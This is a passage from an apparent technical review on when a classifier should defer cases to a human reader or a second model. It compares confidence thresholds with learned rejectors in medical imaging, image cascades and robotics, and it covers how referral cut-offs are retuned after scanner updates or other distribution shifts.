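Setting α = 0 gives up the guarantee of consistency. On type C exams, if the reader's errors are independent of the diagnosis, it cuts the weight of the more likely diagnosis from 0.65 to 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26, while the weight of "refer" stays at 0.60. The network would then refer type C exams even though the model is more accurate on them than the reader. This setting also strengthens Leitão and colleagues' objection that a jointly trained classifier can't stand in for an absent reader.

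Joint training matters less when the classifier is flexible, and the argument for estimating the reader advantage doesn't depend on it.

### Where confidence misleads

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three conditions under which a threshold on confidence can perform much worse than the optimal rule. One is that the second decider is a specialist, who is nearly always right on some inputs and close to guessing on the rest. A threshold refers every input on which the model is uncertain, including those on which the specialist is worse than the model. Type C is a mild version of this. *Predict Responsibly* gives a medical example, in which a model is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment and the doctor is even worse. The model should decide these cases despite its uncertainty. If the doctor also tends to misjudge a particular group of patients, referring that group's uncertain cases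 exposes those patients to the doctor's bias.

Noisy labels are another such condition. Suppose the recorded diagnosis for some images is random. Both deciders then agree with the record only by chance, and the reader advantage is zero. If the model's confidence is accurate, it is low on these images, so a threshold refers them first and wastes the reader's time. Soen and colleagues make a related point with a rule that gives more weight to the labels the expert predicts well. The rule refers ambiguous cases only if the ambiguity favours the expert.

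How much this matters in a clinic depends on the source of the noise. If a clerk entered the wrong diagnosis, the reader may be right about the patient and wrong only according to the record. A rejector trained on such records would learn not to refer exams on which the reader does help. If the image doesn't contain the answer, a reader with no other information is guessing, and the referral is wasted.

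A threshold can fail under distribution shift even when the reader is perfect, because the model's confidence may no longer match its accuracy. Consider a finding that is ten times as common in patients with a disease as in those without it. In training data where 1% of patients have the disease, a patient with the finding has odds of 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%, so a well-trained model calls the exam normal with 91% confidence. At a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, the odds are 10 to 4 and the probability is 71%. If the model still reports 9%, it is wrong on 71% of these exams, but its uncertainty u is only 0.18, so a threshold of 0.4 would not defer any of them to the reader.

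The example doesn't show that a learned rejector would do better. A rejector fitted to readings from the original population would have learned that the model is usually right on such exams, and would also keep them. To do better, it would need readings from the new clinic, or at least from a population where the model's weakness on ill patients is visible. Jitkrittum and colleagues concentrate on changes in how common each class is, and leave inputs unlike any in the training data to future work. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) still describes the reliability of confidence-based routing under shift as largely unexplored.

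### Readers who know more than the model

A radiologist may have information that the model lacks, such as earlier scans or a conversation with the patient. *Predict Responsibly* includes this in its definition of the problem, where the model has data X and the reader has X and further data Z. An image that is ambiguous to the model may be clear to the reader, so h(x) can be well above anything a model could reach from the image alone.

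*Predict Responsibly* simulates readers of this kind with a second network. On a dataset of criminal defendants, the task was to predict reoffending, and the simulated reader was also given whether each defendant had reoffended violently. Its error rate was 24%, against 29% for the model. The researchers then flipped 30% of the reader's answers for defendants below the average age, which left it less accurate overall than the model. Combining the two still beat using either alone, but only when the rejector had been trained on the reader's answers. That rejector referred more of the older defendants, on whom the reader was reliable. The test favours learning because the reader's weakness depended on age, which was one of the model's inputs. The reader's extra information was also part of the outcome it had to predict.

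Real readers can have useful information without being more accurate. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) compared a standard risk score with physicians' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The score is computed from nine characteristics, such as blood pressure and pulse. The physicians' decisions matched what the patients turned out to need in 55% of cases, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have matched in 79%. But the physicians were cautious and admitted 99% of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome, whereas the cut-off would have admitted 73% of them.

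Alur and colleagues tested whether the physicians used anything beyond the nine characteristics by forming 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine. In 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome (urgent treatment, death or a return to hospital within 30 days). In 42 of these, the patient with the bad outcome was the one they had admitted. Such a split would very rarely occur by chance. Admission might itself have made urgent treatment more likely, but at these hospitals a different specialist usually decided whether to give it.

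No algorithm that uses only the nine characteristics could have told the patients in a pair apart. This is a good reason to let physicians decide some cases, but a weaker reason to learn which cases to refer. A rejector with the same nine inputs treats both patients in a pair alike, and it runs before the physician has talked to either. It can only learn which kinds of patient are those for whom such a conversation tends to help. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) develops this idea by grouping inputs that no model of a chosen type can tell apart, and using human judgment in the groups where it improves on every such model.

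If the inputs don't help predict where the reader does well, the best available estimate of h(x) is the reader's average accuracy for every case. The learned rejector is then equivalent to a threshold rule but takes more work to build. Jitkrittum and colleagues add a less obvious case, in which the second decider is a model whose probabilities are exactly right for the inputs that both models share. That model's confidence may vary a great deal between inputs. But the first model was trained to estimate the same probabilities, so if it does that well, a rejector without fresh data is unlikely to improve on the first model's confidence.

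## Which rule picks the right cases in experiments

When nothing in the inputs indicates where the reader does well, a learned rejector is worth training only if it finds the classifier's errors better than the classifier's own confidence does. In *Towards Better Selective Classification*, Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested this on three methods that train a network to abstain without using a reader's answers. SelectiveNet has a separate output that scores whether to keep each image, while Deep Gamblers and Self-Adaptive Training add a class for abstention.

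Feng and colleagues trained each network by its original method, then ignored the trained selector and ranked the images by their highest class probability. The network and the test images stayed the same, so any difference comes from the ranking. The table gives the percentage of errors on retained images from ImageNet100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes.

| Method | Images retained | Trained selector | Highest class probability |
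|---|---|---|---|
| SelectiveNet | 80% | 6.00 | 4.47 |
| SelectiveNet | 50% | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Deep Gamblers | 80% | 5.21 | 4.52 |
| Deep Gamblers | 50% | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 80% | 5.20 | 4.46 |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 50% | 1.18 | 0.88 |

Class probability did better in every row, though at 50% the gap for Deep Gamblers is smaller than the variation between training runs. On photographs of food, switching to class probability cut the error of Self-Adaptive Training from 4.89% to 3.52% with 70% of images retained.

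The three methods had looked good in earlier work because their classifiers were slightly better. Without abstaining, they classified 86.2% to 86.5% of the ImageNet100 images correctly, against 85.7% for an ordinary network. Using the trained selector to decide when to abstain lost part of that benefit. Feng and colleagues point out that a selector has its own parameters, which can fail on new images even where the classifier does not.

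Training a network to abstain can also ruin the classifier. SelectiveNet needs a separate network for each target share of retained images, and the one built to keep 10% misclassified 99% of the images it kept, which is no better than guessing among 100 classes. Ranking by class probability did not fix this. Feng and colleagues suspect that the training loss let the network ignore nearly all of its images.

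### Specialists and generalists

These tests had no second decider, so they could not show any benefit from taking its strengths into account. Jitkrittum and colleagues looked for that benefit in a cascade of two networks. They trained the small one on all of ImageNet and the larger one on every dog image plus a fraction of the other images. The larger network is a generalist when that fraction is 100%, but at 2% it can recognize 119 classes of dog and little else. A third network, the rejector, received the small network's class probabilities and learned from held-out images how the larger network would compare with the small one.

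When the second model was a generalist, the learned rules did little or no better than a confidence threshold, as Lemma 4.1 suggests. When it was a dog specialist, they did better, especially at low referral rates. The learned rules referred mainly pictures of dogs, whereas the threshold also referred pictures of other things. The learned rules could do this without access to the pictures because, when the small network splits its probability between two breeds, the breed is uncertain but the split indicates a dog.

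Jitkrittum and colleagues also tried a rule that uses the second model's actual confidence on every image, and found the same pattern. The gain therefore comes from information about the second model and doesn't depend on a particular way of training a rejector. Such a rule would be useless in a real cascade, because it runs the second model on every image and so saves no computation.

Two further experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. In one, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 classes and trained both models on the resulting data. The learned rules were more accurate than the threshold over a large range of referral rates. They had learned not to refer images on which the first model's confidence was extremely low, because the second model did no better on them.

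In the other experiment, some classes had 500 training images each and the rest had 50, while the test set had equal numbers of each class. The larger network was better than the smaller one at classifying the rare classes. A rejector trained on the difference between the two models' correctness learned to send images from those classes to the larger network. When all classes had 500 training images, the rejector brought little or no gain.

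Soen and colleagues ran variants of these experiments with eleven repetitions and added MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. On clean data, a confidence threshold and the learned rules performed about equally well. On skin images with a specialist as the second model, the threshold and one of the learned methods both did extremely badly. A rejector trained on the difference in correctness did well there, though its results varied a lot between runs. It failed badly on tissue images with another specialist. The scorer that Soen and colleagues propose came first or second in the corrupted settings. A hospital that chose to use a learned rejector based on such results would still need to determine which one suited its setting.

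The rejectors in this experiment also had an advantage that a hospital may lack. Soen and colleagues damaged the data used to train the two models, but they trained the rejectors on clean images like those in the test. To have the same advantage, a hospital would already need labelled cases from the new conditions, with the second decider's answers on them. The second deciders in both studies were networks, and the researchers had created their weaknesses by withholding or spoiling training data. Their accuracy stayed fixed, whereas Mou and colleagues consider readers whose accuracy drifts.

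Where the second model is a larger version of the first, a good single score can even beat a learned rule. Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, tested this on 75,000 queries from a working system that picks out names in text, using language models of 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Kotte used past queries to convert the small model's margin between candidate words into a probability of error, then set one threshold on that probability to minimise cost. This cut running costs by 31% at an F1 score of 0.91. (F1 combines the share of extracted names that are right with the share of all names that the system finds.) At the same F1, it beat both a threshold on entropy and a threshold learned in the style of an earlier cascade system. Like learned deferral, converting the margin takes labelled data, but it fits only one rising curve.

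### The price of a flexible rule

Jitkrittum and colleagues also analysed what a rejector loses when it learns from a limited number of cases. They start from their bound of twice the root-mean-square error in the estimated reader advantage, and split the squared error into two parts:

extra cost ≤ 2 × √(approximation error + estimation error)

The approximation error is the average squared gap between the true reader advantage and the best estimate that the chosen kind of network can express. It would remain even with unlimited data. For example, if reader advantage depends on breast density and the rejector has no input related to density, no number of past readings will close the gap.

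The estimation error comes from having only a sample. It grows with the variety of functions the network can represent, because a more flexible network has more ways to fit chance patterns in the data. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of past cases.

If the approximation error is 0.0009 and the estimation error is 0.0016, the bound is 2 × √0.0025 = 0.10, or at most ten extra errors per 100 cases. Sixteen times as many past cases would cut the estimation error to a quarter, 0.0004, and the bound to about 0.072. Even unlimited data would leave the bound at 0.06. This is a worst case, so the real loss may be much smaller, but in this example more data helps slowly. A simpler network lowers the estimation error and usually raises the approximation error. A plain confidence threshold is the extreme case, with a single number to choose and no way to represent the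 reader.

The estimation error mattered in the dog experiment. When Jitkrittum and colleagues trained the second model on 8% of the non-dog images, it learned a little about every class, and its advantage over the first model became harder to predict. The rejector trained on the difference in correctness then did well on its own training images and poorly on new ones. They had limited its hidden layers to 64 and 16 units to prevent overfitting, but with 1,000 class probabilities as inputs, the first layer alone has 64,000 weights. Soen and colleagues suggest that overfitting may also explain the failure on tissue images.

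### Glaucoma with noise and blur

Wundram and Baumgartner compared the two kinds of rule on 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which show glaucoma. They used 70% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing, so the test set has roughly 300 glaucoma images. All seven methods use the same basic network, ResNet50. Two learn to refer, in one stage or in two. The other five apply a threshold to an uncertainty score, which is u for a single network and the variance of ten predictions for an ensemble, SWAG, MC dropout and a Bayesian neural network. The Bayesian network learns a bell-shaped distribution for each weight during training and draws weights from it.

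Before any referral, the seven methods ranked diseased eyes above healthy ones about equally well, but at a cut-off of 0.5 they detected very different shares of the glaucoma images. SWAG detected 70.5%, the ensemble 49.4% and the Bayesian network 39.0%.

On ordinary test images, balanced accuracy on the retained images rose with the first referrals for both learned methods, but began to fall at a referral rate of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. It rose steadily for u, SWAG and the Bayesian network but fell with MC dropout. Wundram and Baumgartner do not list the ensemble among the methods that behaved as expected, even though it was best at ranking diseased and healthy eyes.

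The Bayesian network's scores were so close to zero that separating them would have taken thresholds that differ in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Wundram and Baumgartner lowered the threshold in 200 steps and decided against finer ones. A cut-off at a percentile of validation scores would avoid the need for such fine steps, since it depends only on the order of the cases. But with scores this close together, a slight change in the images could move many cases across the cut-off.

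The two-stage rejector refers mostly glaucoma images, which looks worse on these curves than it might be in a clinic. This method's classifier recognises 44% of glaucoma images, so out of 300 it recognises about 133 and misses 167. If the rule refers 100 of the recognised ones, the AI keeps 200 glaucoma images and recognises 33 of them. Its accuracy on glaucoma falls from 44% to about 17%, which lowers balanced accuracy, but the number of missed patients is still 167. If the rule instead refers 100 glaucoma images at random, accuracy on the rest stays at 44% and the curve stays flat, even though 56 patients whom the AI would have missed now go to a doctor.

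So a harmless referral lowers the curve, and the benefit of a very helpful one doesn't show up in it. Still, a falling curve means that the rule referred images the classifier handled better than the remaining ones, which is a poor use of a doctor's time.

To simulate shift, Wundram and Baumgartner added five levels of noise and, separately, five levels of blur to the test images. Blur changed little for most methods. With noise, the two-stage rejector's balanced accuracy fell at every referral rate, and only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they referred more images. Wundram and Baumgartner conclude that uncertainty methods are more robust than learned deferral. However, u from a single network, which can be computed by hand, did not improve with more referrals under noise. SWAG was the best method overall, but its score can't be computed by hand.

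They also tested a real shift, using photographs from a camera absent from the training data. No model classified these images acceptably, so comparing the referral rules on them would have been pointless.

### Which score, and which training

The gap between SWAG and MC dropout is at least as striking as the gap between learned rules and thresholds. Wundram and Baumgartner applied dropout at a single point near the end of the network, so all ten predictions for an image shared nearly all of their computation. The predictions may therefore have varied too little to give a useful score.

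Segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image and a rule can refer single pixels, provides similar evidence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), an adaptive rule that referred 25% of the pixels removed 42.4% of the errors with MC dropout. With test-time augmentation, which compares the predictions for altered copies of the same image, it removed 79.5%. A single global threshold on the MC dropout score removed only about 0.8% of the errors for each 1% of pixels referred, less than random selection would. Multiplying the score by one minus the model's confidence, which didn't require training a rejector, raised this to about 4.5% because it cancelled false alarms on pixels where the model was sure.

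Konuk and colleagues, however, found that MC dropout performed about as well as six other methods in their study of ovarian tumours. They computed certainty from the class probabilities or their entropy, not from the variance, so the weakness may come from using variance as the score rather than from dropout itself.

The glaucoma study also puts learned rejectors at a disadvantage that has little to do with shift. Neither learned method used any reader's answers, so neither could do better than an accurate uncertainty score. The study can therefore show the losses from training a rejector, but not the possible gains when a reader is better at some cases than others.

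The learned curves are also hard to interpret because the model is retrained for each referral rate, so the classifier changes along with the referral rule. Feng and colleagues avoided this by ranking the same network's images in two ways. A movable cut-off would probably also have closed the gaps at high referral rates, where Wundram and Baumgartner struggled to find suitable costs. They selected the two groups of models differently, the learned ones by their loss on validation data and the others by how well they ranked diseased eyes. They acknowledge that two learned methods and one dataset are a narrow basis, and plan to test more methods and other tasks such as emergency X-rays.

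### A trained "uncertain" answer in new buildings

A recent robotics experiment suggests the opposite. *CLOSER* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules for deferring in a robot that searches an unfamiliar home for a bed. When the robot sees something across the room that may be a bed or a sofa, it can end the search there, dismiss the object and move on, or defer the decision and go closer. Deferring here leads to a better view instead of a person, but the choice is still between answering now and getting help.

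Both rules start from the same image-and-text model and the same training images. Under the threshold rule, the model answers only yes or no and defers when the probability of its answer is below a fixed number. Wu and colleagues chose that number using validation images from HM3D, a collection of scanned buildings. Under the learned rule, the model is trained to give a third answer, "uncertain". According to Chandrasekaran, a threshold acts on a model that has learned only yes and no, while a trained third answer gives the model a way to represent insufficient evidence.

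For training, an image is labelled "uncertain" if the object covers less than 2% of the picture, fills less than 40% of the box drawn around it, or is more than three metres away on average. These labels depend on the view of the object, not on any model's mistakes. This may matter, because Doku's classifiers, which learned from a recommender's past errors, lost much of their accuracy under shift.

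The table compares the two rules on new HM3D buildings, a different collection called MP3D, and computer-generated hard cases. A deferral is correct when the image has insufficient evidence, and a false stop occurs when the robot accepts the wrong object. All figures are percentages.

| Test images | Correct deferrals, threshold | Correct deferrals, CLOSER | False stops, threshold | False stops, CLOSER |
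|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM3D | 81.4 | 84.6 | 12.6 | 7.5 |
| MP3D | 63.7 | 82.1 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Generated hard cases | 46.8 | 79.2 | 23.4 | 9.8 |

The two rules perform similarly on familiar data but differ widely on new data. Wu and colleagues explain that the threshold depends on how confidence was distributed in the validation images. In new buildings, the model gives confident answers on poor views, so the threshold no longer catches them. They kept the threshold fixed throughout, so the results don't show how much performance retuning it would have recovered.

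The result is impressive, but it does not isolate the effect of the trained answer. CLOSER also uses a second small network to combine up to four views of the object, and it had an extra round of training on its own errors. On single HM3D images, a model with a plainly trained "uncertain" class deferred correctly on only about 67% of poor views, against about 81% for the threshold. It did better on clear views, recognising 83.6% of the targets against 79.8%, so the threshold may have been set to defer more often. Adding generated images and written reasons to the training raised correct deferrals to 78%, and the complete system reached about 85%. Only the complete system was tested on new data, so it is unclear how much of its resilience comes from the third answer and how much from having four views.

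The scoring favours CLOSER as well. The test defines insufficient evidence by the same rule about size, filling and distance that produced CLOSER's training labels. If the threshold model correctly recognises a bed from four metres away, its answer counts as a failure to defer. False stops are a fairer measure because they are real mistakes, and on MP3D the threshold model made twice as many as CLOSER. The generated hard cases are weaker evidence, because CLOSER had learned the "uncertain" answer partly from images of that kind.

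In full searches, deferring was of limited use until the robot also moved to get a better view of the doubtful object. With one navigation system, the third answer cut false stops from 19.4% to 8.7% of searches but raised wrongly dismissed targets from 13.8% to 15.1%, because the robot often wandered off without getting a better view. When Wu and colleagues added a program that steers the robot towards the doubtful object, false stops fell to 6.4% and wrongly dismissed targets to 9.3%. Overall success rose much less, from 63.6% to 66.1%, because many of the searches that no longer ended in a mistake ran out of time or failed in some other way.

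### Errors made with confidence

The threshold failed in new buildings because the model gave wrong answers with high confidence. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured how common such confident errors are in satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They then added cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity.

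Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under grade-three cloud and 15% under the heaviest cloud. Almost all the models became overconfident. On clean data, abstaining on the least confident 10% of images raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank to about zero as the corruption got worse and became slightly negative for four encoders.

Part of that decline is arithmetic. If every case left out were an error, leaving out 10% would raise accuracy from 84% to 93%, but from 15% to only 17%, because most of the errors would remain. A second measure in the study partly allows for this by taking the area under the selective-risk curve and subtracting the area that a perfect ranking would give. The excess was 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 under grade-three cloud and 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. At the average accuracy in each condition, a random ranking would score roughly 0.15,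 0.37 and 0.28. The excess for confidence was therefore about a quarter of the random score on clean images, half under grade-three cloud and seven tenths under the heaviest. Confidence became a much worse guide to errors, but it was still better than a random ranking.

Common fixes helped little. Temperature scaling, which rescales all of a model's confidence scores using one number fitted on clean data, left the calibration error under cloud almost unchanged. Ensembles helped somewhat. A Gaussian-process classifier, which treats its parameters as uncertain, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

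Lehmann and colleagues tested no learned rejector, and their results give little reason to expect that one with the same information would do better. If the class probabilities are as extreme for a clouded field as for a clear one, a rejector like those of Jitkrittum and colleagues cannot detect the problem from them. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using the encoder's internal numbers instead, for example their distance from those of the training images. This may be hardest for the encoders that need it most, those trained on satellite images. Their internal numbers changed least under corruption, and with strongly displaced images they made confident errors on 14% of the test set, against 6% for encoders trained on everyday photographs.

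Confidence can also be uninformative without any shift. *System Switch* (2026) tested fast models that choose commands in games and can pass a decision to a slower reasoning model. Among the fast models without task-specific training, two of the most accurate had confidence that predicted their errors so poorly that deferring by it was no better than deferring at random. The study also shows how easily such comparisons can make a rule look better than it is. When the researchers chose the fast model and the deferral rate on one set of games and tested them on another, deferring by confidence still gained 8 percentage points over random deferral. But the combination was about 5 points less accurate than the reasoning model alone, a difference within the margin of error.

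Konuk and colleagues tested thresholds with real readers and real distribution shift, using ultrasound images of 3,652 patients from 20 centres. They held out two hospitals in one experiment and 15 types of ultrasound device in another. The AI alone outperformed the doctors at familiar sites but not at new ones. Combining the two still worked better than using either alone. On the unseen devices, the combination's F1 score was about 4% higher than that of the AI or the doctors, and it took 75% less of the doctors' time.

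The simplest score, the highest class probability of an ordinary network, was competitive with the more complex ones, though ensembles did slightly better at unseen hospitals. These figures are for the best point on each curve, so a hospital that had to fix its threshold in advance might do worse. Konuk and colleagues did not train a rejector on the doctors' answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether one would have worked as well at the unseen hospitals.

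## Retuning a threshold at a new site

Wu and colleagues kept their threshold fixed when the robot entered new buildings, and Konuk and colleagues picked the best point on each curve retrospectively. A hospital that buys a referral system can do neither. It starts with the vendor's threshold, sees how the system behaves on local exams, and then must use the cases it has to find a better threshold. A threshold rule seems well suited to this because only one number needs to change.

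Changing the number takes seconds, but finding the right one takes five steps:

1. Collect exams from the new site, some of them with a known outcome, and record the scanner and its software version for each.
2. Run the unchanged model on these exams and compare the scores with those from the site where the vendor chose the threshold.
3. Choose a new cut-off that meets a stated target.
4. Check the cut-off on local exams that played no part in choosing it.
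5. Monitor the scores and the referral rate from then on, and start again if they move.

The target determines how much work the first step takes. If the hospital only wants a certain referral rate, it can set the cut-off at a percentile of the local scores, without any diagnoses. If it wants to limit the AI's errors on retained exams, it needs the true diagnosis for enough of them. Collecting these diagnoses is slow in screening, because cancers are rare and a normal result is only certain once the woman has stayed free of cancer for some years. To find the referral rate with the fewest errors overall, the hospital also needs its own readers' answers.

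### A scanner update in Scotland

One example of these steps comes from a breast screening centre in Grampian, north-east Scotland. Researchers ran a commercial AI system called Mia on 55,916 exams from a three-year screening cycle that ended in March 2019. Mia gives each exam a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of cancer and, with its preset cut-off, recommends recall for scores of 0.1117 or above. The vendor, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had trained and tested Mia on scanners from four manufacturers. These included an older Hologic model, but nobody had evaluated Mia on the newer Hologic model that Grampian used.

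With the preset cut-off, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The cut-off was in the wrong place, but Mia still ranked the exams very well. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random exam with cancer scores higher than a random exam without, was 0.95.

The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 exams to choose a local cut-off. The exams came from 200 women with confirmed cancer, 4,000 with a normal result confirmed by a clear next screen three years later, and 8,000 with a normal result not yet confirmed in this way. The company proposed a cut-off of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted the resulting recall rate by month, it jumped on a different date for each of four scanners. The image headers showed that the cause was a software update from version 1.7 to version 1.8, made to each scanner on the date its recall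 rate jumped.

Mia itself had not changed, but with the cut-off at 0.2938, its monthly recall rate rose from between 8.3% and 13.2% on the old software to between 23.8% and 38.6% on the new, roughly three times as high. The update had no such effect on people, and the first human reader's sensitivity (the share of cancers recalled) and specificity (the share of healthy women not recalled) were both slightly higher afterwards.

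Kheiron then chose a separate cut-off for each software version. The exams taken since the update contained too few cancers for a stable choice, so the researchers supplied another 35 from one of the updated scanners. At this centre, about 8 exams in 1,000 led to a cancer diagnosis, so 35 cancers would normally come from more than 4,000 exams. The final cut-offs were 0.2712 for the old software and 0.4319 for the new. The table gives the results on 45,444 exams, with 303 cancers, that Kheiron had not used to choose the cut-offs.

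| Rule | Recall rate | Cancers detected | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset cut-off | 48.3% | 298 | 98.3% | 52.1% |
| Two local cut-offs | 13.0% | 277 | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 86.1% | 95.2% |

Retuning avoided 16,033 recalls but missed 21 cancers that the preset cut-off would have caught, or one missed cancer for about every 760 recalls avoided. Raising a cut-off inevitably misses some cancers, and whether the exchange is acceptable is a clinical decision. Even after retuning, Mia's recall rate was above the British limit of 9% for double reading, though Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were found only between screening rounds.

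The cut-offs were harder to check than to choose, because calibration had used the 35 extra cancers and left only 31 from the same scanner for testing. Mia detected 26 of these, a sensitivity of 84%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 66% to 95%.

The study covers one product at one centre, so the size of the jump may not be typical. But the centre had to calibrate twice within one screening cycle, and the second calibration happened only because someone had plotted recall by scanner and month. An average over all exams would have hidden the jump. The researchers doubt that most centres could do this themselves, since many lack the data or technical expertise, and they suggest a national framework with representative data for setting cut-offs.

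### What a new cut-off can repair

Suppose a scanner update changes every score according to the same rule g, so that an exam that used to score u now scores u′ = g(u). Suppose also that g is increasing, which means that an exam with a higher old score also has a higher new score. Then

u > t exactly when u′ > g(t)

and the cut-off g(t) refers exactly the exams that t referred before the update. Retuning then undoes the shift completely. If the mix of patients is the same as before, g(t) is also easy to find. The share of exams above it equals the share that used to lie above t, so both cut-offs are at the same percentile.

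If a referred exam falls below an unreferred one in the uncertainty ranking, no threshold can reproduce the old referrals. Take four exams with uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, where the AI is wrong on the first two. A threshold of 0.5 refers only the two errors. After an update, the same exams score 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. Referring both errors now requires a threshold below 0.2, which also refers the third exam. The hospital has to choose between an extra referral and a missed error.

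The Scottish data show an intermediate case. An exam with a score of 0.30 on the old software is above its cut-off of 0.2712, so Mia recommends recall. An exam with a score of 0.40 on the new software is below its cut-off of 0.4319, so Mia does not. No single cut-off can produce both decisions, because the exam to be recalled has the lower score. The scores no longer rank exams correctly across the two software versions, but they may still do so within each version. If so, a separate cut-off for each version can fix the problem, since the image header identifies the version, though this adds one more number to maintain.

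Setting a separate cut-off for each device isn't always enough. University of St. Gallen's *New Publication in Insights into Imaging* (2026) summarises an evaluation of a commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, taken at six sites on three devices. The median score was significantly lower on one device than on the other two, even after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors. Replacing a single cut-off with one for each device reduced the share of exams the AI flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, or by about 1,300 exams. Screening performance improved, but it remained poor on the device with the lower scores.

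If that device had merely lowered every score by the same rule, its own cut-off would have solved the problem, so the AI probably also ranks exams less well there. The Swiss researchers say separate cut-offs may not be enough when an algorithm has had too little training on a device. But the data contain only 130 cancers, or about 43 per device, so the evidence on any one device is thin.

The direction of a shift also affects how soon anyone notices it. In Grampian the scores were too high, and a system that would recall half of all women attracts attention. A device that lowers the scores produces fewer alarms, which can look like an improvement. Similarly, if an update makes a model overconfident, the uncertainty scores fall and fewer exams go to the radiologists. The patients with the most reason to complain don't know that only a machine read their exams.

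### From cancer scores to uncertainty scores

The cut-offs in Scotland and Switzerland apply to a cancer score and decide who is a candidate for recall, so they are evidence about referral only by analogy. The analogy fails in one important respect. The uncertainty score u = 1 − 2|s − 0.5| depends only on how far the cancer score s is from 0.5, so a shift that keeps the order of the s values can still change the order of the u values.

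For example, a threshold of 0.4 on u refers exams with s between 0.2 and 0.8. The AI keeps an exam with s = 0.15 (u = 0.3) and refers one with s = 0.70 (u = 0.6) to the reader. Then an update raises all scores, and the exams now have s = 0.40 and s = 0.90. Their order on s is the same, but u is now 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the rule refers the first and keeps the second. No threshold on u can refer the second without also referring the first.

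The rule has to be retuned on the score s, before s is folded into the uncertainty u. If the update moved scores of 0.2 to 0.45 and 0.8 to 0.95, referring exams with s between 0.45 and 0.95 restores the original referrals. Leibig and colleagues' design can be retuned this way because it has separate lower and upper cut-offs, but the textbook rule with one threshold on u cannot. The cut-off between a positive and a negative diagnosis also has to move, so even a simple threshold rule may need three new cut-offs after a shift that leaves the ranking of the exams intact.

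One study did move an uncertainty threshold to another hospital. In *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation*, Peeters, Alves and colleagues (2024) used an ensemble of 20 networks that estimate the risk that a lung nodule is cancerous. Their uncertainty score is the average entropy of the 20 outputs, which ranges from 0 to 1. Using 883 nodules from a Danish screening trial, they chose a cut-off of 0.51 to refer 10% of nodules and 0.59 to refer 5%. If all 20 networks give the same answer, a cut-off of 0.51 refers nodules with an estimated risk between about 0.11 and 0.89.

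At a Dutch academic hospital, the same cut-offs marked 27% and 15% of 374 nodules as uncertain. With the first cut-off, readers would have received about 100 nodules instead of the 37 expected at a 10% rate. The scans varied more than in the trial, some with contrast dye and some without, but the patients were also very different. Of the Dutch nodules, 55% were cancerous, compared with 7% of the Danish ones, and the cancerous nodules averaged 28 mm across, compared with 15 mm in the Danish data.

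Moving the cut-off to the hospital's own 90th percentile would restore the 10% rate but would probably be a mistake. Among the referred nodules, the model's AUC was only 0.62 at both sites, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. Among the retained nodules, it was 0.93 in the trial and 0.90 at the hospital. The threshold still identified nodules that the model classified poorly, and the hospital had more of them. Cutting referrals to 10% would return more than 60 of these nodules to the model.

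Keeping the old cut-off would not have made the AI safe either. Peeters and colleagues also measured how many cancers the model detects when it raises false alarms on 5% of benign nodules. Among the retained nodules, it detected just over 80% of the cancers in the trial, but only 34% at the hospital. The hospital figure is imprecise (95% interval 17% to 54%), but the gap is large. Neither the referral rate nor the AUC gave much sign of it, so finding it required local cases with known outcomes.

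### Aligning scores without diagnoses

One way to correct a shift in scores without waiting years for outcomes is to keep the cut-offs and map the new scores back onto their old distribution. In the simplest form, an exam at the 70th percentile of the new scores receives the score that used to be at the 70th percentile, and likewise for every other percentile. This needs only a limited number of unlabelled images from the new scanner. In tests on mammograms and tissue slides, one such method, unsupervised prediction alignment, could preserve the expected sensitivity and specificity under several realistic changes in image acquisition.

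A centre like Grampian could try alignment soon after an update, without waiting for dozens of new cancers. Alignment also corrects s before the fold, so the old band of referred probabilities and the old cut-off for diagnosis both become valid again. But it never changes the order of exams from the same scanner, so it can't help where a new cut-off would fail because the exams are poorly ranked.

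Aligning the new site's scores with the old site's also assumes that the mix of patients is the same. Suppose 10% of patients are ill at the old site and 20% at the new one, and at both sites the model scores every ill patient above 0.5 and every healthy patient below it. The 0.5 threshold then works at both sites without any adjustment. But only the top 10% of scores at the old site were above 0.5, so alignment pushes the second-highest 10% at the new site below 0.5, and half of the ill patients there are misclassified as healthy.

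Whether to align the scores therefore depends on why they moved. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues warn that a repair meant for one kind of shift can do serious harm when applied to another. They distinguish prevalence shift, where the disease becomes more or less common, from covariate shift, where the images change because of new scanners or different patients. Both can move a model's outputs similarly, so a histogram of scores may not reveal the cause.

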